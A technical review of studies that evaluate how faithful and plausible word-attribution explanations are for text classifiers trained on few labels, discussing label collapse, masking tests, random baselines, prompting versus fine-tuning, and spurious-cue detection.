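Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) encountered label collapse in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*. They tested three instruction-following decoder models, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, before and during ten passes of fine-tuning. The datasets were e-SNLI; FEVER, where the model decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim; and MedicalBios, where it picks one of five medical occupations from a short biography.

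The fine-tuned models for e-SNLI and FEVER were trained on 5,000 labeled examples, which is not scarce, so the untuned models are more relevant to someone with few labels. On e-SNLI, the untuned models' accuracy was 31 to 38%, when guessing among the three labels would give about 33%. On FEVER, which has two labels, it ranged from 45 to 70%. On MedicalBios, the models reached 83 to 90% without fine-tuning.

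To test faithfulness, Fayyaz and colleagues masked as many words in each text as humans had highlighted and counted how often the predicted label changed. They masked either words picked by attribution methods, words the model listed when prompted for the most important ones, random words, or the human highlights. They also tested masking all the words. The table gives the percentage of changed predictions on e-SNLI, before and after fine-tuning.

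| Words masked | Mistral | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top words by input times gradient | 0 → 41 | 2 → 46 | 23 → 46 |
| Words named by the model | 1 → 16 | 1 → 33 | 15 → 22 |
| Random words | 0 → 27 | 1 → 27 | 18 → 28 |
| Human highlights | 1 → 50 | 1 → 50 | 24 → 51 |
| All words | 0 → 69 | 0 → 57 | 79 → 81 |

Before fine-tuning, hiding the entire text changed none of Mistral's or Llama-2's predictions, so their results at that stage cannot show whether an attribution method is faithful. A researcher who reported only these results might have concluded that input times gradient is unfaithful. After fine-tuning, it clearly did better than choosing words at random on all three models. Words that the models named themselves did worse than random words on two of the three.

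A model biased toward one label can also seem responsive to its input. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3 labeled more than 80% of the e-SNLI pairs "entailment", yet masking everything changed 79% of its predictions. It apparently defaults to one label for ordinary text and another for masked text. Masking the top words by input times gradient changed 23% of its predictions, but masking random words changed 18%, so most of that effect had little to do with which words were masked.

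Fayyaz and colleagues also attribute the low numbers on FEVER to label bias, but this explanation fits less well. Masking "all" words changed under 2% of the untuned models' predictions, while masking a few random words changed 12 to 13% for Mistral and Llama-3. Perhaps masking "all" words hid only the evidence and left the claim readable, and the models may have judged the claim using what they already knew rather than the evidence. Under either explanation, the test is uninformative about the evidence, but the remedies differ.

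A low rate of changed predictions can come from a weak model that uses none of the words or from a model that can use many of them interchangeably. On MedicalBios, masking the human highlights changed 44% of Mistral's predictions before fine-tuning and only 14% afterwards. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the tuned model had learned more cues, so the unmasked words were enough for it to keep its answer. Across the passes of fine-tuning, the rate of changed predictions correlated positively with accuracy on e-SNLI (0.53 to 0.68) and negatively on MedicalBios (−0.60 to −0.91).

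Agreement with human highlights also depended on accuracy. On FEVER, the correlation between accuracy and how well input times gradient agreed with the highlights was 0.97 for Mistral, 0.90 for Llama-2 and 0.70 for Llama-3. On MedicalBios, where accuracy had little room to rise, the correlations were 0.58, −0.09 and 0.61 respectively, and only the last was significant at the 5% level, by a narrow margin. For words that the models named themselves, agreement showed no consistent trend with accuracy.

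The gains in agreement are less impressive than these correlations suggest. On a 0-to-100 scale, Llama-3's agreement on FEVER rose from 35.3 to 36.3, while random words would score 33.9. Llama-2's rose more, from a worse-than-random 31.0 to 38.1. The correlations are also calculated across successive stages of the same training run, in which many things change together. Every stage used the same 5,000 labeled examples, so the correlations do not show how agreement would change with the number of examples.

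Before running a removal test, researchers can repeat the most useful part of this experiment by masking the whole text in a few hundred unlabeled examples and counting how many predictions change. The test cannot work if almost none do. Even if many do, it is worth comparing the labels before and after masking, because the model may only have switched from predicting mostly one label to predicting mostly another, as Llama-3 seems to have done.

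### Is masked text a fair test?

Even for a model that performs well, text full of masks is unlike anything in its training data for the task. A prediction may change because a word the model relied on is gone, or because the masked input is unfamiliar.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, put this objection more carefully. They argue that for a single trained model, removing the words clearly caused the change, but people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, then explains its predictions by masking the word. Every explanation depends on the model's output for a lone mask token, which never occurred in the training data. That output comes from pre-training, the training settings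 and the random seed.

This worry is greater with eight labeled examples, because the data have had so little influence on the model. A new classification layer may still be close to its random starting weights, so its response to a string of masks could be almost arbitrary. A prompt-based encoder may handle masks more reliably, since the template's blank is a mask token and masks appeared throughout pre-training. If so, the same test is fairer to prompt-based models than to fine-tuned ones, which complicates comparing them.

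The method of removing words also affects accuracy. Hase and colleagues compared five methods on BERT and RoBERTa, removing the same random words each time. Blocking attention to the words or replacing them with mask tokens hurt accuracy least. Setting their embeddings to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10 percentage points more on SST-2 with BERT. This raises some doubt about Integrated Gradients, whose inventors recommend an all-zero baseline for text.

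### Training the model on masked text

The obvious way to answer the objection is to train the model on masked text too. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training example, with the same label but most of its words removed at random. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets, and accuracy on text with missing words rose by as much as 22.9 points.

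Training with the extra masked examples also changed which explanations looked best. Anchors is a method that searches for a set of words that almost always preserves the prediction. On SNLI, the source of e-SNLI's sentence pairs, Anchors had a better sufficiency score than LIME after ordinary training (11.9 against 20.0, on a percentage scale where lower is better). After training with the extra masked examples, LIME scored better, at 27.1 against 31.0. Anchors' advantage on the ordinary model evidently depended on how that model reacted to unfamiliar input.

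In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) extended the idea to any amount of masking. They left half of each training batch intact and masked each text in the other half at a random rate between 0 and 100%. On fully masked text, which reveals only its length, an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa did worse than always guessing the most common label. Masked training removed this problem without lowering average accuracy on intact text.

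They also measured the area between the removal curve for an attribution method and the curve for random masking. For a fully collapsed model the two curves coincide and the area is zero, so collapse does not raise the score in this version. On SST-2, erasure had an area of 0.52, Integrated Gradients 0.32, and input times gradient −0.04, slightly worse than random. Erasure has an advantage here because it masks words to compute its scores, and the model now handles masks well.

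The results of Madsen and colleagues do not show that masked training would work with only eight or sixteen labeled examples. The smallest of their 16 datasets had 200 training examples, and the next smallest had 1,992. Masked training also took roughly twice as many passes through the data. One reason to doubt that it would work with so few examples is that masked texts keep their original labels. Masking "gorgeous", "witty" and "seductive", for example, leaves "a ___ ___ ___ movie", still labeled positive. Among thousands of reviews, similar remnants occur with both labels, so the model can learn that they are uninformative, but with only eight reviews it may learn that "movie" is positive. Masked training could then strengthen the accidental cues that the explanation is supposed to reveal.

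A result on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions with 7,542 training examples, hints in the other direction. Ordinary fine-tuning on it did less to make masked text unfamiliar to the model, according to a statistical test of the model's internal vectors. Madsen and colleagues suspect that the dataset was too small to make RoBERTa completely forget the mask token. If they are right, a model fine-tuned on eight examples should forget even less. But pre-training for masked language models usually masks only about 15% of tokens, so remembering the mask token would not prepare a model for text that is 80% masks.

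A more promising route is to move the masking into pre-training, which needs no labels. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a model that the company Guide Labs pre-trained to restore text at every level of masking from none to all. They argue that a removal test is valid only if the model has trained on the altered inputs, and Steerling-8B meets this condition before anyone adapts it to a task. A classifier built from it with eight examples might still not respond sensibly to masked reviews, because learning to fill in a missing word is different from learning to classify without it. The company's report includes no experiment that tests this.

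### Comparison with random words

Basu and Chakraborty object that training on altered text changes the model, while the user wants to understand the original. This objection matters if the user has already deployed a model, but matters less if they can deploy the one trained on masked text. Basu and Chakraborty instead propose keeping the model unchanged and comparing the effect of removing the words each explanation selects with that of removing random words, which makes the text equally unnatural.

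The test keeps the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, alters the rest and computes how much of the prediction survives:

retention = [*F*(kept words) − *F*(empty text)] / [*F*(full text) − *F*(empty text)]

It then repeats this for 50 random sets of the same size. The *win rate* is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, so random scores would achieve 50%. Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient scores on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English datasets. When they deleted the other tokens, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and scoring method had win rates below 50%. Fourteen of these used gradient scores, which were often highest for function words at the start of a sentence, such as "a".

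Results also depended on how Basu and Chakraborty removed words. They either deleted the words or replaced them with random ones from other texts, after filtering out words that give away the label. For "a gorgeous witty seductive movie", keeping "gorgeous" and "seductive" and deleting the rest gives a win rate of 92%. Replacing the rest gives "gorgeous a seductive an" and a win rate of 68%. For Llama-3.2's attention scores on e-SNLI, deletion gave 86.4% and replacement 42.6%, so the same explanations looked very faithful in one test and worse than random in the other. Switching methods moved 5 of 28 attention results across the 55% threshold they use for positive evidence.

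They recommend reporting both and treating disagreement as real uncertainty. This seems right, but agreement is weaker evidence than they suggest, because both methods produce text that no one would write.

Random comparisons do not make the test reliable when the model can't do the task. With each of three differently worded prompts, GPT-2's accuracy on e-SNLI was 31 to 34%, about the same as guessing. Yet the win rate of its gradient scores was 14.7%, 24.0% or 68.6%, depending on the prompt, and that of its attention scores ranged from 63.7 to 95.5%. A high win rate is possible in principle, because an explanation can be faithful to a bad model. But a user who saw only the 95.5% could easily conclude that the model understands the task.

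The retention formula can also reverse the ranking of word sets when a model is biased toward one label. Suppose a model gives its favored label a probability of 0.90 for empty text and 0.85 for a particular review. The denominator is then negative. If the top-scoring words alone get 0.89, their retention is 0.2, while random words that get 0.86 have a retention of 0.8. The random words win even though the model was more confident with the top-scoring ones. Users should therefore check the sign of the denominator before interpreting a win rate.

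Basu and Chakraborty also tested sentiment data in six other languages. These are the win rates for attention under deletion for three of the seven models, in percent:

| Language | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 16 | 81 | 63 |
| German | 49 | 39 | 83 |
| Hindi | 65 | 45 | 50 |
| Chinese | 58 | 49 | 61 |
| Turkish | 30 | 73 | 79 |
| Arabic | 62 | 63 | 57 |

No language is consistently easy or hard. French has both the lowest value in the table and one of the highest. Each language also has its own dataset, so a difference between two rows may be due to the texts. To check this, Basu and Chakraborty machine-translated 200 English film-review sentences into French and German. On the translations, GPT-2's win rate was 37.6% in French, more than twice its rate on native French reviews, and 34.1% in German, down from about 50% on native texts. GPT-2 therefore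 did slightly better in French than in German on the same content, although it had done much worse in French on native texts.

The results therefore do not support a ranking of languages, and Basu and Chakraborty do not claim one. The results are also limited evidence about languages with little data, since French, German and Chinese have plenty of written text.

### What sufficiency does not predict

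A user with little data might also hope to use sufficiency to decide which human highlights to collect for training. If the highlighted words alone are enough for a model to make the right prediction, they should be useful for teaching it. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) tested this idea with four small language models and six datasets that mark the relevant words.

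Sufficiency here is the probability of the correct label given the full text minus its probability given the highlights alone. One kind of model was trained to pick out the highlighted words. The other was trained on the ordinary classification task, with an extra penalty if its attention differed from the highlights. If sufficiency measures how informative highlights are, good sufficiency scores should accompany good performance from both kinds of model.

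Sufficiency was unrelated to how well models learned to find the highlighted words. Across datasets, it had the expected link with better classification only for BERT, and with six datasets that link was far from significant (a correlation of −0.49, *p* = 0.33). For individual texts, the link was sometimes reversed, with models tending to classify texts correctly more often when the highlights alone were *less* sufficient. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the sufficiency score mainly reflects how the rest of the text affects the prediction, and propose calling it "contextual impact".

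Part of the reversed link follows from the formula. The difference can be large only if the full text gives the correct label a high probability, which usually means that the model classifies the text correctly. Kamp and colleagues used full training sets, the smallest with about 4,000 examples, but the same limit is tighter for weak models. If a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.33 for every full text, the difference cannot exceed 0.33, no matter how uninformative the highlighted words are.

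## Comparing prompting and fine-tuning from eight labeled examples upwards

With only eight labeled examples, a prompt-based encoder usually predicts more accurately than a fine-tuned one. Zhou and colleagues found that prompt-based models also had more plausible explanations when labels were scarce. However, fine-tuned models explained with Shapley Value Sampling had more faithful explanations than prompt-based ones at every training size.

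### Two tasks and six training sizes

Zhou and colleagues used two English datasets that include human highlights. The first contains tweets, which the model labels positive or negative. They left out neutral tweets because annotators had mostly highlighted the entire text. The second is e-SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs.

| Task | Labels | Training examples | Test texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 2 | 8, 32, 128, 512, 2,048 and about 11,900 (all) | 1,449 |
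| e-SNLI | 3 | 8, 32, 128, 1,024, 16,384 and 549,367 (all) | 9,825 |

They adapted three encoders, BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, in four ways. One was ordinary fine-tuning. The other three used a template:

- *Manual* adds a handwritten template, such as "It was ___." after the tweet, with the fillers "great" and "terrible". Training updates all the weights.
- *BitFit* uses the same template but updates only the bias terms.
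- *BFF* searches automatically for a template and fillers, then updates all the weights. For tweets, the search came up with "This is ___." and the fillers "ragged" and "soldiers".

All three prompting variants train on the labeled examples, so the study compares two ways of training. It does not include a prompt-based model without this training, which would have shown how plausible the explanations were beforehand. For each trained model, Zhou and colleagues computed attention, Integrated Gradients and Shapley scores.

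Smaller training sets also allowed fewer weight updates. Training ran for thirty passes through the data in batches of two, which gives at most 120 updates with eight examples and 480 with 32. Fine-tuning adds a classification layer that starts from random weights, so short training probably hurts it more than it hurts prompting. Longer training might have reduced the fine-tuned models' disadvantage at eight examples.

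It is also unclear whether "eight examples" means eight labels in total. Zhou and colleagues chose among twelve combinations of training settings by validation accuracy, using four-fold cross-validation. If they split the eight examples into four parts of two, accuracy on each part could only be 0, 50 or 100%, which is a poor basis for choosing among twelve combinations. If they validated on a larger labeled set instead, the models benefited from labels that a user with only eight would not have. The automatic search may have a similar problem, since the paper lists one template per task and not one per training size. If the search used more than eight labels to find a template, BFF had an unfair advantage at eight examples.

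### Plausibility

Prompt-based models agreed better with the human highlights than fine-tuned models at small training sizes, but the order reversed as the training sets grew. To test these differences, Zhou and colleagues treated the two smallest sizes for each task as low-resource and the two largest as high-resource. All the low-resource differences were significant, with *H* = 73.86 for tweets and *H* = 29.24 for e-SNLI (*p* < 0.001 for both). None of the high-resource differences was significant, so fine-tuned models' apparent lead there may be due to chance.

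*H* comes from the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks the results of all groups together and checks whether some groups rank higher than others. It is equivalent to

*H* = (*N* − 1) × (variation in ranks between groups) / (total variation in ranks),

where *N* is the number of results. Zhou and colleagues write "H(89)", which suggests 90 results per test. If so, differences between groups account for 73.86/89 = 83% of the variation in ranks for tweets, but only 33% for e-SNLI. Two groups can account for at most about 75%, so the tweet test must have compared more than two. Some of the 83% may therefore reflect differences among prompting variants or attribution methods, and not between prompting and fine-tuning.

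The *p*-values also overstate the strength of the evidence, because the test assumes independent results, but these came from only three pre-trained encoders and the same test texts. Prompting's lead on both tasks is more reassuring, although two tasks are still not many.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that prompt-based models do better because they learn the task from fewer examples. This seems likely, given how poorly a new classification layer performs after ten examples. But a model that has learned more of the task also makes fewer mistakes, and mistakes lower the measured plausibility even if the explanations are no worse.

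### Explanations of wrong predictions

Human highlights mark reasons for the correct label, but Zhou and colleagues computed attribution scores for the predicted label. When the model was wrong, they were therefore comparing reasons for two different labels.

The effect can be severe with two labels. Their probabilities add up to 1, so anything that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. If Shapley values or Integrated Gradients are used to explain these probabilities, the scores for "negative" are the scores for "positive" with the signs flipped, which reverses the ranking of the words.

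The ranking *gorgeous*, *seductive*, *movie*, *witty*, *a* had an average precision of 0.92. Suppose another model responds to these words in the same way but is so biased towards the negative label that it still labels the review negative. A faithful explanation of that prediction reverses the ranking: *a*, *witty*, *movie*, *seductive*, *gorgeous*. The highlighted words are now at ranks 2, 4 and 5, and the average precision is (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/5)/3 = 0.53. A random order would average 0.73, so the second model's explanation scores worse than random even though the model responds to the words as the first one does.

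Over a whole test set,

measured plausibility = accuracy × (plausibility when right) + (1 − accuracy) × (plausibility when wrong).

Suppose the explanations of a prompt-based model and a fine-tuned model both have an average plausibility of 0.62 when the model's prediction is right and 0.44 when it is wrong, but the prompt-based model is right 85% of the time and the fine-tuned model 55% (these figures are invented). Their overall plausibility scores are then 0.593 and 0.539. The prompt-based model appears to have better explanations, although the two models differ only in accuracy.

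This could produce the pattern that Zhou and colleagues found, since they report that prompting also performed the task better when labels were scarce. If more data closes the gap in accuracy, it should also close any gap in plausibility that mistakes cause. This is only an inference, however. Their paper does not separate right predictions from wrong ones, so it is unclear how much of prompting's lead in plausibility comes from mistakes.

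Mistakes are probably not the whole explanation. When Fayyaz and colleagues compared attribution scores with human highlights, they computed the scores for the correct label, which removes the mismatch. Fine-tuning on e-SNLI still raised the agreement between input times gradient and the highlights for all three of their models, by 2 to 11 points on a 0-to-100 scale. So learning a task can make explanations more plausible for reasons unrelated to which label they explain. Their models were much larger, though, and had 5,000 training examples.

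In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) also explained the correct label, and compared two older types of network, an LSTM and a CNN, on e-SNLI. The LSTM was slightly more accurate (an F1 score of 0.79 against 0.77), but its gradient norms agreed less with the highlights (0.50 against 0.60). Evidently, one model's explanations can be more plausible than another's for reasons other than accuracy.

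The most direct check would be to recompute the scores for the correct label and see whether prompting still leads. For tweets, this could take almost no work. If the stored scores explain two probabilities that add up to 1, a researcher only needs to flip the signs wherever the model was wrong. For e-SNLI, which has three labels, a researcher would have to run the models again to get the scores.

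Attention weights are the same whichever label is being explained, so they offer another check. If prompt-based models also lead on attention scores alone, the mismatch cannot be the reason for that lead. Zhou and colleagues report that all their low-resource comparisons were significant. If they tested attention separately, at least part of the advantage is real.

A third option is to compare only texts that both models label correctly. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, do something similar with four language models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, on sentiment and on signs of forced labor in news articles. They ask a model for the relevant words only after it has given the right answer. This works well for sentiment in English, where the models were almost always right, but less well for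 weak models. A model that labels every tweet positive is right about all the positive ones regardless of their words, so keeping only the right answers would retain many meaningless explanations.

The mismatch can also work in the opposite direction. *UNIREX* (2021) calls comparison with human highlights noisy for the same reason, and describes a model that selected words much like those the annotators had highlighted but often predicted the wrong label. People who tried to guess its predictions from the selected words did badly, even though its explanations scored well on agreement with the highlights.

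### Faithfulness

Zhou and colleagues measured faithfulness with the removal curve, relative to human highlights. Faithfulness depended heavily on the attribution method. At every training size, fine-tuned models with Shapley scores were more faithful than prompt-based models, and prompt-based models with attention scores were the least faithful.

The lead of fine-tuned models is hard to interpret at eight or 32 examples because some of these models may have collapsed. The lead is more credible with the full training sets because the models do perform the task.

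Even then, the test may be biased against prompt-based models if their performance falls more slowly as words are masked. The slower fall increases the area and makes the explanations look less faithful. Subtracting the area for human highlights should correct some, but perhaps not all, of this bias.

Every pair of attribution methods differed significantly in faithfulness. Shapley scores and human highlights did not differ significantly, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that the two are comparably faithful. But the lack of a significant difference does not show that they are equally faithful. Nor are human highlights an upper limit on faithfulness, because they mark the words that a person would rely on, which may not be the words that affect the model's prediction. If a model has learned from eight reviews that "movie" means positive, masking "gorgeous" and "seductive" will hardly change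 its prediction, and a method can match the highlights in the removal test without finding "movie".

These results support the paper's conclusion that prompting is better than fine-tuning for extracting explanations when labels are scarce, but only for plausibility. Someone looking for accidental cues needs faithful explanations, and fine-tuned models with Shapley scores gave more faithful ones. That probably doesn't justify fine-tuning with eight labels, because few people would accept a much less accurate classifier to get a more faithful explanation of it.

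### Vicuna and RoBERTa with eight examples

Calculating attribution scores for a large chat model takes a lot of computing power, so Zhou and colleagues tested Vicuna only with eight examples, on 100 test texts per task. They compared it with RoBERTa-large trained with BitFit, the best individual model in their main experiment.

In the table below, higher plausibility scores and lower faithfulness scores are better. The faithfulness scores are presumably differences from the human highlights, as in the main experiment, because the area itself could hardly be zero.

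| Task and model | Plausibility: attention | Integrated Gradients | Shapley | Faithfulness: attention | Integrated Gradients | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, RoBERTa | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Tweets, Vicuna | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| e-SNLI, RoBERTa | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| e-SNLI, Vicuna | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

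Shapley Value Sampling has the best result on both tasks and both measures for Vicuna, but never for RoBERTa. For RoBERTa, Integrated Gradients is the most faithful method on both tasks, and Shapley scores are the least plausible of the three on e-SNLI. The paper's abstract says Shapley Value Sampling "consistently outperforms" the other two methods. This holds for the averages over models and training sizes, but not for the best prompt-based encoder with eight examples, the case that matters most to someone with few labels.

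Many of these differences are too small to mean much. If the standard deviation of average precision across texts is 0.25, which is a guess, an average over 100 texts has a standard error of 0.025. On that assumption, the RoBERTa plausibility results are practically tied. The 0.12 gap between attention and Shapley scores for Vicuna on both tasks is probably real.

The random baseline for plausibility averages 0.436 on tweets and 0.476 on e-SNLI. For RoBERTa, all three methods beat it by about 0.12 or 0.13 on tweets but by only 0.02 to 0.05 on e-SNLI, where Vicuna's attention scores were worse than random. Zhou and colleagues describe the plausibility of prompt-based models in low-resource settings as considerably higher than random, which is fair for tweets but generous for e-SNLI with eight examples.

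Vicuna's faithfulness on e-SNLI looks excellent, but the paper doesn't report Vicuna's accuracy. In experiments by Fayyaz and colleagues, similar chat models without fine-tuning did little better than guessing on e-SNLI. Those models had no examples in the prompt, so Vicuna may have done better, but a collapsed model would also produce differences near zero.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that their findings seem to transfer to large language models, but the table supports this only in part. It contains no fine-tuned model, so it cannot show whether prompting beats fine-tuning for decoders. Vicuna and RoBERTa also differ in size, in how they use the examples and in their label words. The tweet prompt instructed Vicuna to decide the sentiment of a sentence and answer only "yes" or "no", so only the eight examples indicated which word meant positive. RoBERTa could use "great" and "terrible",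 which are obviously related to sentiment.

### Is Shapley Value Sampling the best method?

In the main experiment, Shapley scores were significantly more plausible on average than attention or Integrated Gradients scores for both tasks. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because Shapley Value Sampling measures a word's effect in different contexts. For example, to score "good" in "good day", it measures the effect of "good" both alone and together with "day". They argue that Integrated Gradients does not do this, and that context is especially important in models like BERT.

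This explanation is a conjecture that they did not test. Integrated Gradients also takes context into account in its own way, because each gradient depends on all the words in the text. One could test the conjecture by checking whether Shapley's lead is larger for texts where words strongly affect each other's meaning, such as those with negation.

Zhou and colleagues also looked at 20 texts per dataset for each method. Attention often gave a high score to one token, perhaps because the model had collected information about the whole sentence there. The ranking of the remaining words may then depend on tiny differences in their scores. Integrated Gradients tended to give negative scores to function words, such as "the" and "of", which probably reduces its agreement with annotators who highlight whole phrases.

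The negative scores also show that Zhou and colleagues kept the signs when they combined the coordinates of each token's embedding into one score. Whether the signs are kept can matter more than which attribution method is used. Atanasova and colleagues combined the coordinates of input times gradient both by averaging them, which keeps the sign, and by taking the square root of the sum of their squares (the L2 norm), which is never negative. The table shows some of their results for BERT with full training sets.

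| Scores | Plausibility, e-SNLI | Plausibility, tweets | Removal area, tweets (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.297 | 0.573 | 56.5 |
| Shapley Value Sampling | 0.511 | 0.716 | 53.0 |
| Input times gradient, average | 0.356 | 0.620 | 55.5 |
| Input times gradient, L2 norm | 0.624 | 0.774 | 37.0 |

With the L2 norm, input times gradient was clearly better than Shapley Value Sampling on both tasks, but with the average it was worse. It also takes far less compute. For e-SNLI, Shapley Value Sampling and random scores have exactly the same removal area and standard deviation. This may be a copying error, so the tweets are better evidence on faithfulness.

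The random averages in this table differ from those of Zhou and colleagues, so plausibility scores from the two papers are not directly comparable. The tweet averages differ partly because Atanasova and colleagues kept neutral tweets, in which most words are highlighted. It is less clear why their random average for e-SNLI is so much lower. The comparison within their table is still valid, and it counts against the idea that good scores require trying words in many contexts.

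Zhou and colleagues did not test L2 norms, and Atanasova and colleagues tested neither Integrated Gradients nor small training sets, so it is unknown whether the L2 norm would also beat Shapley Value Sampling with eight examples. Since the L2 norm takes little compute, a user with few labels might as well compute both. If the two rankings disagree, at least one of them is a poor guide to the model. The L2 norm is also useful for comparing weak models on two-label tasks because it ignores signs. It gives the same ranking for both labels' probabilities, so wrong predictions do not reverse the ranking.

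### Later work

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison across training sizes. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) come closest in *Explanation Bias is a Product*. By their summary of the earlier result, more training data usually makes explanations more plausible but not more faithful. They see no clear effect of model size in the comparison of Vicuna (13 billion parameters) and RoBERTa-large (355 million).

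Kamp, Bakker and Blok did not vary the amount of data in their experiments, but they included models that failed to learn. They fine-tuned BERT and a newer encoder, ModernBERT, on 8,000 meaningless sequences with random labels. Plain gradients applied to BERT strongly favored certain positions in the text, although position had no connection with the labels. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which they checked on sequences of punctuation marks, were close to zero for all six attribution methods and did not single out plain gradients. They call for more research on models that only partially learn a task, and expect the two measures to be only partially reliable for them. Many models trained on a few dozen examples probably learn their task only partially.

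## What highlighted words show about models trained on a few examples

To find out what a model that has only partly learned its task bases its predictions on, a researcher can collect the top-scoring words from many texts and see which words go with which predicted label. If "movie" often scores highly in reviews that the model labels positive, for example, the model may have picked up an accidental cue. *Pathologies of Pre-trained Language Models in Few-shot Fine-tuning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to BERT-base and RoBERTa-base as the training data grew from nothing to 1% of the full set.

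### Accuracy and prediction bias

The study covers three tasks, each with one dataset for training and a second, less familiar one for testing:

- Sentiment: film reviews (IMDB), then Yelp reviews.
- Whether one sentence implies another: SNLI, then MNLI, which draws on more genres.
- Whether two texts mean the same: pairs of questions from Quora (QQP), then pairs of sentences from Twitter.

All the models were ordinary fine-tuned models. 1% of IMDB is about 200 reviews, but 1% of SNLI is about 5,500 sentence pairs, so the IMDB results are the most relevant to someone with few labels.

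Chen and colleagues measured how strongly a model favors one label as follows:

prediction bias = |(*T*₁ − *T*₂)/(*T*₁ + *T*₂) − (*D*₁ − *D*₂)/(*D*₁ + *D*₂)|

*T*₁ and *T*₂ are the numbers of test texts that the model gives the labels it predicts most and least often, and *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the numbers of texts that actually have those labels. If half of 1,000 reviews are positive and the model calls 800 of them positive, its prediction bias is 600/1,000 − 0 = 0.6. The maximum bias is 1 when the labels are balanced and approaches 2 when they are very unbalanced.

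| IMDB training reviews | BERT accuracy | BERT bias | RoBERTa accuracy | RoBERTa bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.7% | 0.97 | 50.2% | 1.00 |
| 9 | 60.3% | 0.41 | 58.1% | 0.61 |
| about 20 | 70.8% | 0.13 | 78.6% | 0.10 |
| about 100 | 84.7% | 0.05 | 89.6% | 0.01 |
| about 200 | 85.5% | 0.05 | 90.3% | 0.01 |

A bias of 0.97 means that BERT without fine-tuning labeled about 98.5% of the reviews positive. Chen and colleagues describe this as a bias of the pre-trained model, but the new classification layer presumably still had its random starting weights, so the model may have favored the positive label by chance.

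Models without a new layer can be biased too. *RBCorr* (2026) gave several recent models a few examples in the prompt and found that they favoured "No" on yes-or-no questions. Larger and instruction-tuned models were usually less biased. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) found that in 33 of 45 cases, the label that dominated the predictions was the one the model already preferred when given no examples.

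Accuracy alone can hide such a bias. Before training, RoBERTa labeled every Twitter pair a paraphrase and was right 18.9% of the time. After training on about 36 question pairs, it labeled every Twitter pair a non-paraphrase, and its accuracy rose to 81.1% because that is the share of Twitter pairs that are not paraphrases.

A model can also be nearly unbiased on familiar text but heavily biased on other text. With about 550 training pairs, BERT had 69.1% accuracy and a bias of 0.12 on SNLI, but 38.3% accuracy and a bias of 0.93 on MNLI. Explanations of its MNLI predictions therefore describe a model that gives almost every pair the same label.

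### Which words go with which label

Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 test texts from each dataset and computed scores by Shapley Value Sampling. They kept the ten highest-scoring tokens of each review, or the top six for the other tasks, and sorted them by the label the model had predicted. To find the words most closely tied to a label, they used *local mutual information*:

LMI(word, label) = *p*(word, label) × log[*p*(label | word)/*p*(label)]

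Here *p*(word, label) is the share of all highlighted words that are this word and come from a text with this predicted label. The logarithm compares how often the label appears with this word to how often it appears with highlighted words in general.

Suppose 1,000 words are highlighted, split evenly between the two labels. "The" occurs 50 times, 40 of them in reviews that the model labeled negative, so its score for the negative label is 0.04 × ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.019. "Awful" occurs ten times, always with the negative label, and scores 0.01 × ln(1/0.5) = 0.007. "The" therefore ranks well above "awful", although "awful" is the more reliable sign of a negative prediction.

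When BERT was trained on nine reviews, the words most closely tied to its negative label were common words unrelated to sentiment. With about 100 reviews, the top words for the negative label were "bad", "not", "no" and "worst", and the top ten for the positive label included "great", "good" and "love". Chen and colleagues conclude that the early gain in accuracy, from 49.7% to 60.3%, came from irrelevant words and "is not reasonable".

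Part of this pattern could come from the statistic, local mutual information. *Mitigation of Diachronic Bias in Fake News Detection Dataset* (2021) uses it because it picks out frequent phrases. When *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (2021) applied it to training data, without using attribution scores, the top-ranked tokens were typically stop words (such as "the" and "of"), negation words, punctuation and numbers.

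Chance makes this worse. Suppose that ten words are highlighted in each of 1,000 reviews, that the labels are evenly split, and that "the" makes up 500 of the 10,000 highlighted words but has no real connection to either label. About one time in six, at least 261 of these occurrences will have the negative label instead of the expected 250. At 261, "the" scores 0.0011, slightly more than "awful" would score if it occurred 15 times and always with the negative label. A list of top words can therefore include several common words by chance.

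However, the statistic alone cannot explain why "bad" and "worst" appear in the list with 100 training reviews, because Chen and colleagues used the same statistic at every training size. The model's predictions, the scores or both must have changed. A useful control would be to pick ten random words from each review, keep the model's predicted labels and compute the same list. If random words produced much the same list for the model trained on nine reviews, the original list would be little evidence of what that model relies on.

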